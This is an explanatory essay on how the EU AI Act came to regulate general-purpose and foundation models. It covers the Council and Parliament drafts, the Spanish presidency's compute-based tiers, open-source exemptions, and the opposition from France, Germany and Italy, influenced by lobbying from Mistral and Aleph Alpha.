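# Open-source exemptions and the systemic-risk tier in the EU AI Act

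## How the draft law treated general-purpose AI before autumn 2023

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since August 2024, is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. These models can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into many products. The provider of a model is the company or person that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. Providers must document their models and adopt a policy on copyright. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also test for serious dangers and reduce them. The Act exempts most open-source models from some of the basic duties, but models with systemic risk get no exemption.

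The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, contained none of these rules. The member states' governments and the European Parliament each added their own over the next two years, and the attempt to reconcile the two versions almost caused the law to fail in late 2023.

### How the Union makes a law

Most EU laws pass through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission, the EU's executive, writes a proposal. The elected Parliament and the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, then each settle on an amended version. Because both must approve the same text, their negotiators meet with the Commission in closed sessions, called trilogues, to agree on one before the two institutions vote.

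The government holding the Council's presidency speaks for the Council in these sessions. The presidency rotates every six months, and Spain held it in the second half of 2023. Before conceding a point, the presidency must get a revised mandate from the member states' ambassadors. The Spanish presidency's note for the trilogue of 18 July 2023, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), illustrates the routine. Officials set the three institutions' texts side by side in columns, with a fourth column for the draft agreement, and coloured a row green once negotiators had provisionally settled it. On two open topics, the presidency asked the governments how far they would move towards the Parliament's position.

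The Council usually decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the Union's population. Four states with more than 35% of the population can block a decision. France, Germany and Italy together have nearly half the population, so they need only one more state to block a deal.

### A law about uses

The Commission modelled its proposal on product safety law. Under that law, the maker of a toy, machine or medical device must show that it meets the safety requirements for that type of product, and then affix the CE mark, before selling it. In the AI Act, the provider of an AI system takes the manufacturer's place.

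The Commission sorted AI by what people use it for. It proposed to ban a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It listed a limited number of high-risk uses, in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and required providers of systems for those uses to meet standards of data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity before selling them. For chatbots and deepfakes it wanted only disclosure, so that people would know they were dealing with a machine or with artificial content. It proposed no new mandatory duties for other AI systems. The Commission estimated that high-risk applications would make up no more than 5% to 15% of all AI applications, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the December 2023 deal.

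Under this scheme, a system's class depends on what the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* calls its "intended purpose". The purpose and circumstances of the system's use matter as well as the function it performs. A program that ranks documents by similarity would be unregulated in a library catalogue but high-risk if its maker sold it for sorting job applicants.

The proposal barely addressed companies that supplied models or data for use in AI systems. Under Recital 60 (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law), sellers of "pre-trained models and data" were expected to cooperate, "as appropriate", with the providers of finished systems. The proposal also had no provision on open-source development, as the think tank Open Future noted in *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023).

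### Foundation models, compute and open weights

"Foundation model" was the usual term in 2023 for a large model that a developer trains on broad data, such as much of the public web, and that others can adapt to many tasks. A bank, a hospital and a games studio can all build on the same model, either by training it a little further on their own data or by giving it instructions.

A general-purpose AI model has no single intended purpose, so it did not clearly fit the Commission's scheme. Its developer cannot foresee every use. A company that builds a recruitment tool on the model knows that use, but it seldom knows what the training data contained and often cannot fix a fault in the model. Under the 2021 proposal, that company would still have had nearly all the duties. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* attributes this to the Commission's focus on narrow models for tasks such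 as classifying images, where the maker of the finished system could get what it needed from its supplier.

Later drafts also relied on training compute, a measure of how much arithmetic went into making a model. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them step by step to improve the output. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, that this takes. It is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and the seconds each one runs. For example, a thousand chips that each sustain 3 × 10^14 operations per second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. This total is different from FLOP per second, which measures the speed of the hardware. Compute tends to rise with capability, though only loosely, since a smaller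 model with more or better training data can outperform a larger one.

The last distinction is whether a developer keeps the weights private and sells access over the internet, as OpenAI does with its main models, or publishes them for anyone to download. A model with published weights is open-weight. Whether it is also open source depends on the licence and on what else the developer publishes. An open-source licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, while some open-weight licences forbid certain uses or users. The final Act would also require public information on the model's architecture and usage. Publishing the weights matters to a regulator whatever the licence, because the developer can no longer cut off a user or recall a faulty version.

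### The Council's position of December 2022

The governments changed their position over time. In the second half of 2021, the Slovenian presidency explicitly left general-purpose AI out of the law. The French presidency gave it its own title in the first half of 2022, and the Czech presidency finished the text. Ambassadors approved the text on 18 November 2022, and ministers adopted it on 6 December as the Council's "general approach", or negotiating position.

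The text of that approach, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), dealt with general-purpose AI *systems*, which it defined by functions such as speech recognition, question answering and translation. Under Article 4b, the high-risk requirements would apply only to general-purpose systems that might be used as high-risk systems or as components of them. The Commission would first adapt those requirements through an implementing act, secondary law over which the member states keep control, within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. Providers would then check their own compliance, keep technical documentation for ten years and pass the necessary information to companies downstream.

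According to *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* (Tech Policy Press, 2023), the Czech presidency proposed that high-risk general-purpose AI meet all the obligations of high-risk systems. The adopted text was milder because it imposed only certain provider obligations and left the content of the requirements to the later act. The delay suited governments whose views were diverging.

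Article 4b also adjusted the product-safety logic. Wherever the high-risk rules mentioned a system's intended purpose, they were to be read as referring to its *possible* high-risk use. The Council thus kept the law centred on uses but extended it from intended uses to possible ones.

Article 4c exempted providers from Article 4b if they explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or accompanying information. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes this as a way to avoid regulation through a use policy, and for many providers it might have been. But the exclusion had to be made in good faith, it was invalid if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse, and a provider who learned of misuse had to take proportionate measures against it. Those conditions would have been a poor fit for open-weight release. A company that sells access can close an account,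 whereas a developer who has published the weights can do little beyond changing the licence of the next version.

The Council's general approach mentioned open source only once, in Article 3(1b), which defined general-purpose AI systems to include those placed on the market in any way, "including as open source software". Open Future overlooked this phrase when it wrote that the text had no provisions on open source, but it correctly recognised that the law would cover open developers of general-purpose AI. The main relief available to these developers was an exclusion for systems made solely for scientific research.

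The employers' federation BusinessEurope objected that any broad regulation of general-purpose systems contradicted the Act's risk-based approach, and it called for an impact assessment because nobody knew the effect on open source. The objection has some merit, because a duty based on a possible use falls on many systems that no one will ever use that way. But leaving the duties entirely downstream puts them on companies that often cannot carry them out.

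### The Parliament's position of June 2023

At first, the Parliament went no further towards regulating models than the Commission had. Its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, published a draft report in April 2022 with no amendments on general-purpose AI, as Open Future recorded at the time. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the Council's ambassadors had closed their text twelve days earlier, but the Parliament was running late and could still respond. While its political groups were looking for a compromise, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google released the new Bing, GPT-4 and Bard respectively. Two committees adopted the text on 11 May 2023. The full Parliament adopted it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

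The Parliament's new Article 28b placed duties on the model itself, whatever anyone later did with it. It applied to foundation models, which the Parliament defined by three features: training on broad data at scale, a design meant for general output, and adaptability to many different tasks. Inside Privacy (2023), a blog of the law firm Covington, went through the main duties. Providers had to:

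- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, before and during development;
- examine their data sources for suitability and bias;
- reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity;
- meet sustainability standards;
- write technical documentation and instructions for companies downstream;
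- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of models for generative AI also had to disclose that a machine had made the content, build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

This text required the registration entry to describe the computing power and time used to train the model, but did not otherwise mention compute. Neither the Parliament nor the Council used compute as a threshold. A modest foundation model from a university group would have been subject to the same Article 28b duties as GPT-4.

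The Parliament was the first of the three institutions to write an open-source exemption. Article 2(5e) exempted AI components under free and open-source licences, unless a provider placed them on the market as part of a system that was high-risk, prohibited or subject to the disclosure rules. Its last sentence withheld the exemption from foundation models. That sentence is clumsily drafted and could be read as cancelling only the "unless" clause, which would exempt open foundation models completely. Article 28b rules out this reading, because it applied its duties to foundation models "provided under free and open source licences".

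The recitals left it unclear whether Article 28b covered a developer who only uploaded an open-source foundation model. The article's duties applied before a provider made a model available on the market or put it into service, but recital 12b said that publishing free and open-source components on an open repository should count as neither. If a foundation model is such a component, uploading it would not trigger the duties. Open Future considered the text ambiguous. Stability AI, in *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*, drew the same inference from the recitals but pointed out that the articles did not support it, since they defined "putting into service" to include any supply of a model to a deployer. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles. Stability AI had released the image model Stable Diffusion and had every reason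 to prefer the lenient reading, so its caution carries some weight.

The remaining exemption was small. Much useful AI either is a foundation model or interacts directly with people, and Open Future doubted that the exemption covered anything beyond components that do nothing on their own. It also feared that Article 28b would protect the largest companies, because only they could afford to comply. It still proposed baseline requirements for all foundation models, including open ones, and additional requirements for models in commercial or large-scale use. EleutherAI, in *Supporting OS in the AIAct*, similarly asked for proportionate requirements that took account of open-source development. Stability AI wanted the law to cover only models above certain levels of capability and versatility. Negotiators took up tiered duties in October 2023.

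Luke Scanlon, a technology lawyer whom Pinsent Masons quoted in *MEPs' EU AI Act proposals focus on 'foundation models'*, rejected the whole approach. He argued that with more than 150,000 open-source models available to developers everywhere, checking each one like a product was hopeless, and regulators could only manage risk and the outcomes of use. The number of models is a much more serious difficulty for a law that covers them all equally than for one that covers a handful.

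### The talks open

The first trilogue took place on 14 June 2023, immediately after the Parliament's vote. Negotiators started with the easier chapters. In its July papers, the Council of the European Union put some agreed wording in square brackets or red type to mark it for adjustment once the institutions had settled larger questions, including foundation models and general-purpose AI.

Meanwhile, public debate had turned to dangers that were not the focus of either text. In March 2023 Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among those who signed an open letter calling for a pause in the development of more powerful AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement came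 too late to influence Article 28b, which the committees had adopted nearly three weeks earlier and whose list of risks reflects the Act's older concerns. In September Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted the statement in her State of the Union speech to the Parliament.

Warnings like these were about what a few frontier models might be able to do, whoever used them. The Council's text focused on possible high-risk uses, and the Parliament's imposed the same duties on every foundation model. Neither text gave negotiators a way to single out the most capable models.

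## The proposal for tiers of rules, October to early November 2023

In a note to the member states' ambassadors on 17 October 2023 (Council of the European Union document 13921/23), the Spanish presidency proposed a way to single out the most capable models. It wanted light duties for every foundation model and heavier ones for "very capable" foundation models and for general-purpose AI systems with very large numbers of users.

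At the trilogue of 2 and 3 October, negotiators failed to agree on how to classify high-risk systems. The presidency hoped to settle that at the next trilogue, on 24 October. For foundation models, it asked the ambassadors only for "early feedback" on an outline without legal wording, and planned to seek a formal mandate before the trilogue of 6 December.

### The three tiers

The presidency had a different reason for each tier. Companies that build on a foundation model need information that only its developer has, so every developer should be transparent. Models with particularly high capabilities, or capabilities that nobody yet fully understands, could pose "systemic risk", such as a danger to life or public health at large, or damage to democracy through mass disinformation. Systems with very many users could raise the risk because so many people rely on them.

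The table gives the main duties. Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses.

| Tier | Criterion | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| All foundation models | Ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently | Document the model, its training and the results of internal red-teaming; evaluate it against standard benchmarks; inform companies downstream and let them test it |
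| Very capable foundation models | Training compute above a threshold | The duties above, plus red-teaming by approved outsiders, a system for assessing and reducing risks, and regular independent checks after release |
| General-purpose systems used at scale | 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users | Red-teaming by approved outsiders; a system for assessing and reducing risks |

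All foundation model providers would also have had to show that they respected copyright holders' refusals to have their work used for training, and to publish a summary of the training content.

The presidency wanted the second tier to cover models whose capabilities went beyond the state of the art. It acknowledged that nobody could yet measure or predict such capabilities reliably, so it used training compute as a proxy. A provider whose model reached the threshold would have to notify a new AI Office within the Commission, and the law would presume that the model was very capable. The provider could argue in the notification that it was not. In exceptional cases, the Office could also add a model that fell below the threshold, notably if scientists had warned about it and an investigation confirmed their concerns.

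The presidency suggested setting the threshold at the amount of compute that the best models of 2024 and 2025 would probably need, since the Act would enter into force around then, but it did not name a figure. It admitted that the research behind using compute as a proxy was very recent and covered only large language models, and that more efficient training would make any figure outdated. The Commission would therefore develop better measures and adjust the threshold. The presidency also suggested two other indicators, the amount of training data and the number of high-risk applications that companies had built on the model.

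The user numbers for the third tier were in square brackets, which marked them as provisional. Both numbers also appear in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 competition law for the largest online platforms. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the December deal borrowed elements of that law and kept the figure of 10,000 business users as a sign of a model's reach. Providers could ask for an exemption if their system did not pose the risks of wide adoption.

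Providers can easily count users who reach a system through the provider's own servers, but the presidency conceded that it had no method yet for counting those who obtain a system through a software library. Open-weight models raise the same difficulty because a developer cannot see who runs a downloaded copy. The outline contained no exemption for open-source models and mentioned them only as a subject for a forum where the AI Office and open-source developers would work out safe practices.

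The AI Office would enforce these rules centrally, while national authorities would supervise ordinary AI systems. The Office could demand documents, organise inspections and, as a last resort, suspend a model. Levies on the two upper tiers could help pay for its staff. The Office would also bring together the providers of very capable models to write a voluntary code of conduct on reducing systemic risks, which the Commission would endorse.

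### Objections from Google and the European AI Forum

Google replied that month with an unofficial position document (a "non-paper") called *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It argued that compute, training data and user numbers were unsuitable for determining risk because they did not reflect what a model produced.

Google accepted that larger models tended to be more capable, but only if the architecture, training algorithm and dataset stayed the same. Developers were constantly changing all three, and small models such as Mistral 7B had performed surprisingly well. Google also argued that two models trained with equal compute would hardly be equally safe if only one had carefully checked data and continuous safety testing.

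The example of the two models is not a good objection to the presidency's proposal, which used compute to decide which providers had to assess their risks. A careful provider could show its care in that assessment. The point about efficiency is stronger, but the presidency had largely accepted it, and so wanted a threshold that the Commission could adjust and a power to include models below it. The argument over compute as a measure of risk continued long after the negotiations.

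Google wanted to drop the third tier. It argued that a provider learns how many users it has only after release, and that a few users in critical sectors could do more damage than millions with trivial requests. But Google acknowledged that wider deployment might make harm from known risks more likely, which was the presidency's reason for having the tier.

As an alternative, Google proposed judging models by their performance in tests. It acknowledged that such tests were not yet well established for AI, so voluntary codes would settle which evaluations to use, which models they covered and what providers should do about the risks. The law would then have stated an objective, and a voluntary process that included industry would have decided who had to meet it. Google also called compulsory outside red-teaming disproportionate because there were no settled standards, qualified testers were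 scarce, and a tester who worked for several competitors might learn their secrets.

Google warned in the non-paper that a less capable model could pose more risk if it was released in a form that let people remove its built-in safety filters. This applies directly to open-weight models, though Google did not use the term.

On the day of the trilogue, the European AI Forum, an association of European AI organisations, published *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) together with Aleph Alpha, a German competitor of OpenAI, and two smaller European companies, Lengoo and Nyonic. The signatories did not oppose tiers, but they rejected compute as the criterion and denied any correlation between a model's FLOP count and its capabilities. Google, by contrast, had accepted a connection under certain conditions. The signatories' technical objection deserves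 little weight because they mistook FLOP for a measure of speed and associated it with ordinary processors, although developers train large models mainly on graphics chips.

They proposed to divide models by openness instead of capability. Every provider would document its model, including the training data, evaluation results and environmental impact, and do its own red-teaming. A provider that also published the model, the documentation of its risks and a guide to responsible use would have no further obligations. Other providers would also need outside red-teaming and a risk assessment before release, and independent audits afterwards. These were nearly the same duties that the presidency had planned for very capable models.

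The European AI Forum justified this by arguing that nobody yet knew how to evaluate foundation models well, mainly because their developers disclosed so little. Publication would let outsiders examine a model, so the state would have less need to arrange an examination. That is a reasonable argument for rewarding openness, but the plan would have exempted even the most powerful open model from outside testing before release, while a start-up with a small closed model would have had to pay for testers. Finding a fault after publication also helps less when the developer cannot recall the weights. And because providers could withhold business secrets and still count as open, the line between open and closed providers would have been easy to blur.

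### The trilogue of 24 October

Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, was confident that rules for foundation models would survive. The day before the trilogue, he told Fleming-Jones (2023), in *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues*, "I don't see any scenario in which it disappears." He saw the question as which models the rules should cover, and negotiators were still looking for technical criteria. He expected any definition to include models such as ChatGPT. This did not quite fit the presidency's outline. Its threshold was meant for the models of 2024 and 2025 and might have missed GPT-4, so ChatGPT would more probably have qualified through its number of users.

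At the trilogue, negotiators agreed on how to classify high-risk systems but only on general guidance for the more powerful foundation models, according to *EU on cusp of agreement on AI Act* (2023), a news brief from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Agreement on a tiered approach still appeared close. Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* reported that negotiators hoped to finish on 6 December.

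The Parliament had made the larger concession. Its Article 28b would have required every provider of a foundation model to reduce risks. Under the tiered approach, only providers in the top tier would have had to do so, and most providers would mainly have had to document and evaluate their models. In return, the Parliament kept the principle that a model's developer has duties whatever others use the model for, which the Council's 2022 text had not accepted. The compromise was also politically attractive because the strictest duties would fall mostly on non-European companies, as Tech Policy Press pointed out.

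The governments had not yet approved any of this. The presidency had entered the trilogue having heard only their first reactions to an outline, and still needed a mandate for the legal text.

### The American threshold

Six days later, on 30 October, US President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which required companies to report to the government on training, security and test results for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. To reach that total in 100 days, a developer would need almost 39,000 chips, each sustaining 3 × 10^14 operations per second. No publicly known model had used that much compute. The Spanish presidency wanted its own threshold to trigger outside testing and audits as well.

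Biden's executive order called for further study of models with open weights and gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report back. The order cited both substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, such as the removal of a model's safeguards.

The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, through The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, Trump asked companies to let the government examine new frontier models before releasing them to other partners. The scheme is voluntary, and officials are to identify the models it covers using classified tests of their cyber capabilities rather than compute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial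 Intelligence* (2026).

### The drafts of early November

The Spanish presidency turned its outline into a draft text on 5 November. The top tier now covered "high-impact" foundation models, with capabilities and performance "well above the average for foundation models" and the potential to spread systemic risks along the value chain. All providers would document what their models could and could not do and show that they complied with copyright law. Providers of high-impact models would also register them in a public EU database, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits.

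A second text, on enforcement, followed on 7 November. The Commission alone would investigate breaches of certain duties, on its own initiative or after a complaint, and could demand access to a model, order a provider to comply or impose sanctions. Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) adds that the text allowed either internal or qualified external red teams to test high-impact models, whereas in October the presidency had called for external testers.

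The new definition also had critics outside industry. *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023), an opinion piece from the civil-society organisation AlgorithmWatch, called it imprecise and objected that it described the model and not its effect on society. The piece argued that a large model was not necessarily unsafe and that someone with bad intentions could do a lot of harm with an average one. Google had said much the same, but AlgorithmWatch drew the opposite conclusion. It wanted more binding responsibility, shared between developers and the companies that deploy their models, and more attention to present harms such as discrimination and the unchecked use of personal data. Other researchers and campaign groups supported the presidency's proposal. Their letter, described in the Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish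 foundation models risk management approach*, called it a balanced refinement of the Parliament's position.

The Parliament mainly objected to the procedure. The presidency wanted the Commission to set the criteria for high-impact models in secondary legislation within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. The Parliament considered the choice of criteria too important to leave to secondary legislation and wanted them in the Act itself.

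On 8 November the offices of Tudorache and Brando Benifei, the Parliament's other lead negotiator, circulated their response to fellow members. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update latest developments and potential roadblocks ahead* (2023), the main criteria they proposed were the amount of training data, number of parameters, computing resources and results of performance benchmarks. The Commission would develop a method for assessing the thresholds and adjust them as the technology changed.

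These criteria overlap because training compute already combines the other two measures of size. For a typical language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Only the benchmarks test what a model can do, as Google had wanted a criterion to do.

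The members were due to discuss the proposal on 9 November. Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reported that the negotiations broke down the next day because France, Germany and other states now opposed the tiered approach itself.

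## The opposition from France, Germany, Italy and Mistral, November 2023

On 9 November 2023, French, German and Italian officials opposed any binding rules for foundation models at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party, where national experts prepare digital laws. The Spanish presidency had lost the support of the Union's three most populous states, which needed only one more state to block the law.

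The Parliament's team cut short a meeting with the presidency's team on 10 November. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member Axel Voss, told IAPP that as he left the room he would have given the Act a chance of "maybe 0% or 10%". By 15 November he was back at 50%. Dragoș Tudorache called foundation models the most difficult of three open issues. The others were biometric identification in public spaces and the division of enforcement between the EU and its member states. He said that negotiators had to solve all three together.

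Negotiators had little time. The year's last trilogue was due on 6 December, Spain would hand over the Council presidency in January, and European Parliament elections would follow in June. TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* reported that the Act could slip to early 2025 if negotiators did not finish by February.

After a joint French and German cabinet meeting in October, Chancellor Olaf Scholz said that the two countries "don't want to affect the development of models in Europe", and President Emmanuel Macron warned against regulation that would stifle innovation. Ministers from France, Germany and Italy then met in Rome and promised to reduce "unnecessary administrative burdens", a phrase they used again in November. This was a reversal for France, whose Council presidency had given general-purpose AI a separate title in the Council's text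 in 2022.

### The joint non-paper of 18 November

On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a non-paper setting out their alternative, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They started from the principle that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". They therefore wanted to separate models from general-purpose AI systems available for specific applications, and to regulate the systems. Meyer (2023) explained in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that, under this approach, the Act would cover OpenAI's ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model that powered it.

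The governments opposed "un-tested norms" for the models themselves and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The codes could follow the principles for advanced AI that the G7 had agreed in its Hiroshima process. They could also follow Article 69 of the draft Act, which encouraged providers of lower-risk systems to adopt codes voluntarily.

The mandatory element was the model card, which every developer would have to publish for each foundation model. It would contain the information needed to understand how the model worked, its capabilities and its limits. The governments' examples, taken from current industry practice, were the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security. Much of this resembles the lightest tier of the presidency's October outline, but the governments left out the copyright duties and the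 right of downstream companies to test a model, and they rejected the heavier tier altogether.

A governance body "could" write guidelines and check the model cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the body would make suspected violations public. Developers would have had some reason to comply even without fines, because a public accusation could drive customers away.

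The governments proposed that no sanctions apply at first, during an observation period whose length they did not specify. If developers repeatedly breached the transparency requirements and did not correct breaches that others had reported, a sanction system "could" follow after an analysis and an impact assessment. Those sanctions would have covered only transparency, so a developer that published an honest model card for a dangerous model would not have faced them.

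The governments also opposed a "two-tier approach" to foundation models. According to a Reuters report in Euronews' *EU AI Act*, they feared that customers would trust small European providers less if the rules bound only the large American ones. Reuters mistakenly attributed this exemption for small providers to the Parliament's June position, in which Article 28b covered every provider of a foundation model. The argument about trust does apply to the tiered approach, but it is an odd one for governments that wanted to spare their start-ups the cost of compliance. A small provider could also have addressed the concern by following the stricter rules voluntarily.

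Reuters described the commitments as voluntary but binding on companies that signed up. The non-paper makes the model card compulsory but leaves it unclear whether a developer would have to join a code. In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Jascha Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions. Bareis went too far in writing that there would be no external check, since the governance body might have provided one. But the question about sanctions was fair, because a developer that ignored the rules would have risked only its reputation, at least until the observation period ended.

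### The arguments of Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Mistral, a Paris start-up founded in the spring of 2023, had released its first model, Mistral 7B, as open weights weeks earlier. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had been arguing for rules on applications since at least early October. In Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), Mensch called Mistral's models a tool, "almost as a programming language". People can use a programming language to write malware. Mensch thought safety was the job of those who build applications with the models.

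Mensch made the same argument on 16 November, two days before the non-paper, in a statement that the programmer Willison (2023) reproduced. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote. He argued that governments do not regulate the programming language C, even though people can write malware in it, but instead ban the malware and strengthen networks. He considered foundation models a more abstract way of programming a computer and saw nothing in their behaviour that justified treating them differently.

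He gave TIME two more practical reasons. Rules on applications would be "the only enforceable regulation", and in Europe they were the only way to prevent "US regulatory capture", by which he presumably meant rules that suited large American companies and shut out their rivals. The second reason is hard to reconcile with what those companies were asking for. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) shows that Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", and that OpenAI had made the same argument shortly before it released ChatGPT. Google had called general-purpose AI "purpose neutral" in the summer of 2022, in a paper that TIME quoted.

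Cédric O made the economic argument. In June 2023 he helped organise *Open Letter EU AI Act* (2023), in which more than 150 executives warned that the Parliament's text would impose disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks. They asked for proportionate regulation that would help Europe compete. O wrote that the provisions on foundation models effectively prohibited European language models from emerging, and in October he warned that the Act could "kill" Mistral.

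The warning has not come true. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that Mensch still thought the Act focused too much on technology but considered it "in a workable state". In September 2026 investors valued Mistral at $24 billion, according to Euronext's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*. This shows that a European model developer can grow under binding rules for models, but it does not settle whether O was right in 2023, because he was talking about a draft that differs from the final Act.

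O made a narrower claim on 13 May 2026, under oath before a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependencies. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques* (2026) records him saying that the rules were not a problem for a company that had raised as much money as Mistral, but were a problem for small newcomers, which had to spend their money on lawyers and compliance staff. He wondered whether anyone could have founded Mistral after the Act. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, replied that people were founding AI start-ups in France every day, but neither she nor O gave figures.

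The corresponding company in Germany was Aleph Alpha, which develops language models for businesses and public authorities. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said at an October 2023 event with the economy minister, Robert Habeck, "Personally, I believe we don't need to regulate foundational technology at all." He accepted rules for particular uses. His position was stricter against regulation than the European AI Forum statement that Aleph Alpha co-signed that month, which accepted documentation and red-teaming for every model.

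Habeck warned at the same event that very large companies might cope with the Act while smaller ones such as Aleph Alpha struggled. When the company announced more than $500 million in funding, he said at its press conference that Europe would not gain much from having the best regulation but no companies. The state of Baden-Württemberg already had a system based on Aleph Alpha's technology, and Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, hoped to use it in the federal administration. After the non-paper, Wissing told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications and not technology "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide".

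After the December deal, Aleph Alpha (2023) also complained that the law contained many undefined terms, and that the resulting legal uncertainty would hurt small providers most. This complaint was more specific than Andrulis's in October, and better rules could have addressed it without leaving models out of the law.

### Cédric O and the evidence on lobbying

O had been close to Macron for years. According to a biography by the PRAIRIE Institute, a French AI research institute, he was a founding member of Macron's party, En Marche, and treasurer of the 2017 campaign. He advised the president and the prime minister on the digital economy from 2017 to 2019, then served as secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder of Mistral and a shareholder through his consulting company, Nopeunteo, and he advised Mistral on public affairs until February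 2024. The chair of the 2026 inquiry read out these facts at the start of the hearing but did not give the size of O's stake. O did not dispute them.

In September 2023, both O and Mensch joined a committee to advise the French government on generative AI. The state also had a financial interest, since the public investment bank took part in Mistral's first two funding rounds, according to Electron Libre's *The BPI's opaque dual investment in Mistral AI*. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on extreme risks from AI, argued publicly with O, saying that former office-holders should stay out of politics related to their old portfolio. In December, French senators criticised O's conflicts of interest, according to PYMNTS's *French Senators Criticize Government's Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023).

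O told the inquiry that his views had not changed "one iota" since he was a minister, and that the provisions he objected to had only entered the text in September 2023. The second statement does not fit his own record, because the open letter he helped organise had already criticised the Parliament's rules for foundation models in June 2023. France's presidency had also proposed its title on general-purpose AI in May 2022, the month he left the government, though that text concerned systems and their possible uses.

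In a press release it published in March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, concluded with two other watchdogs that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had "tipped the scales". In the same release, Felix Duffy of LobbyControl said Aleph Alpha's privileged access in Berlin had led to weaker rules.

Mistral's access to policymakers is well documented, but its effect on their position is an inference. The timing is consistent with influence, and the non-paper's wording is close to Mensch's. The wording is weak evidence, though, because the Commission had built its 2021 proposal around uses, and Google and Microsoft had been arguing for that approach before Mistral did. The governments also had their own reasons. Macron had announced €500 million for AI "champions" in June, and Germany planned to nearly double its public funding for AI research to almost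 €1 billion over two years. Earlier in the trilogues, the German government had told the Bundestag that requirements for general-purpose AI must be predictable, proportionate and achievable.

Industry federations and large American companies lobbied as well as the two start-ups. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 17 November that the German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, had written to the negotiators against two-tier regulation. The large American companies had far more meetings in Brussels than Mistral did. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI in 2023 that senior Commission officials had reported by the autumn, of which 84 were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. These numbers cover the Commission and not the national governments, so they do not explain what changed in Paris and Berlin.

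The best evidence of Aleph Alpha's and Mistral's influence is what ministers said. Habeck named Aleph Alpha as a company that the Act might hurt, and the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, cited Mistral when he said that "before regulating, we must innovate". The two companies had at least persuaded ministers that national industrial policy was at stake. Whether the governments would have taken a softer position without them is unknown. Mistral's claim to be Europe's alternative to the American companies later looked weaker, when *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) found that it had been negotiating a partnership with Microsoft during these months.

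### The case for binding rules

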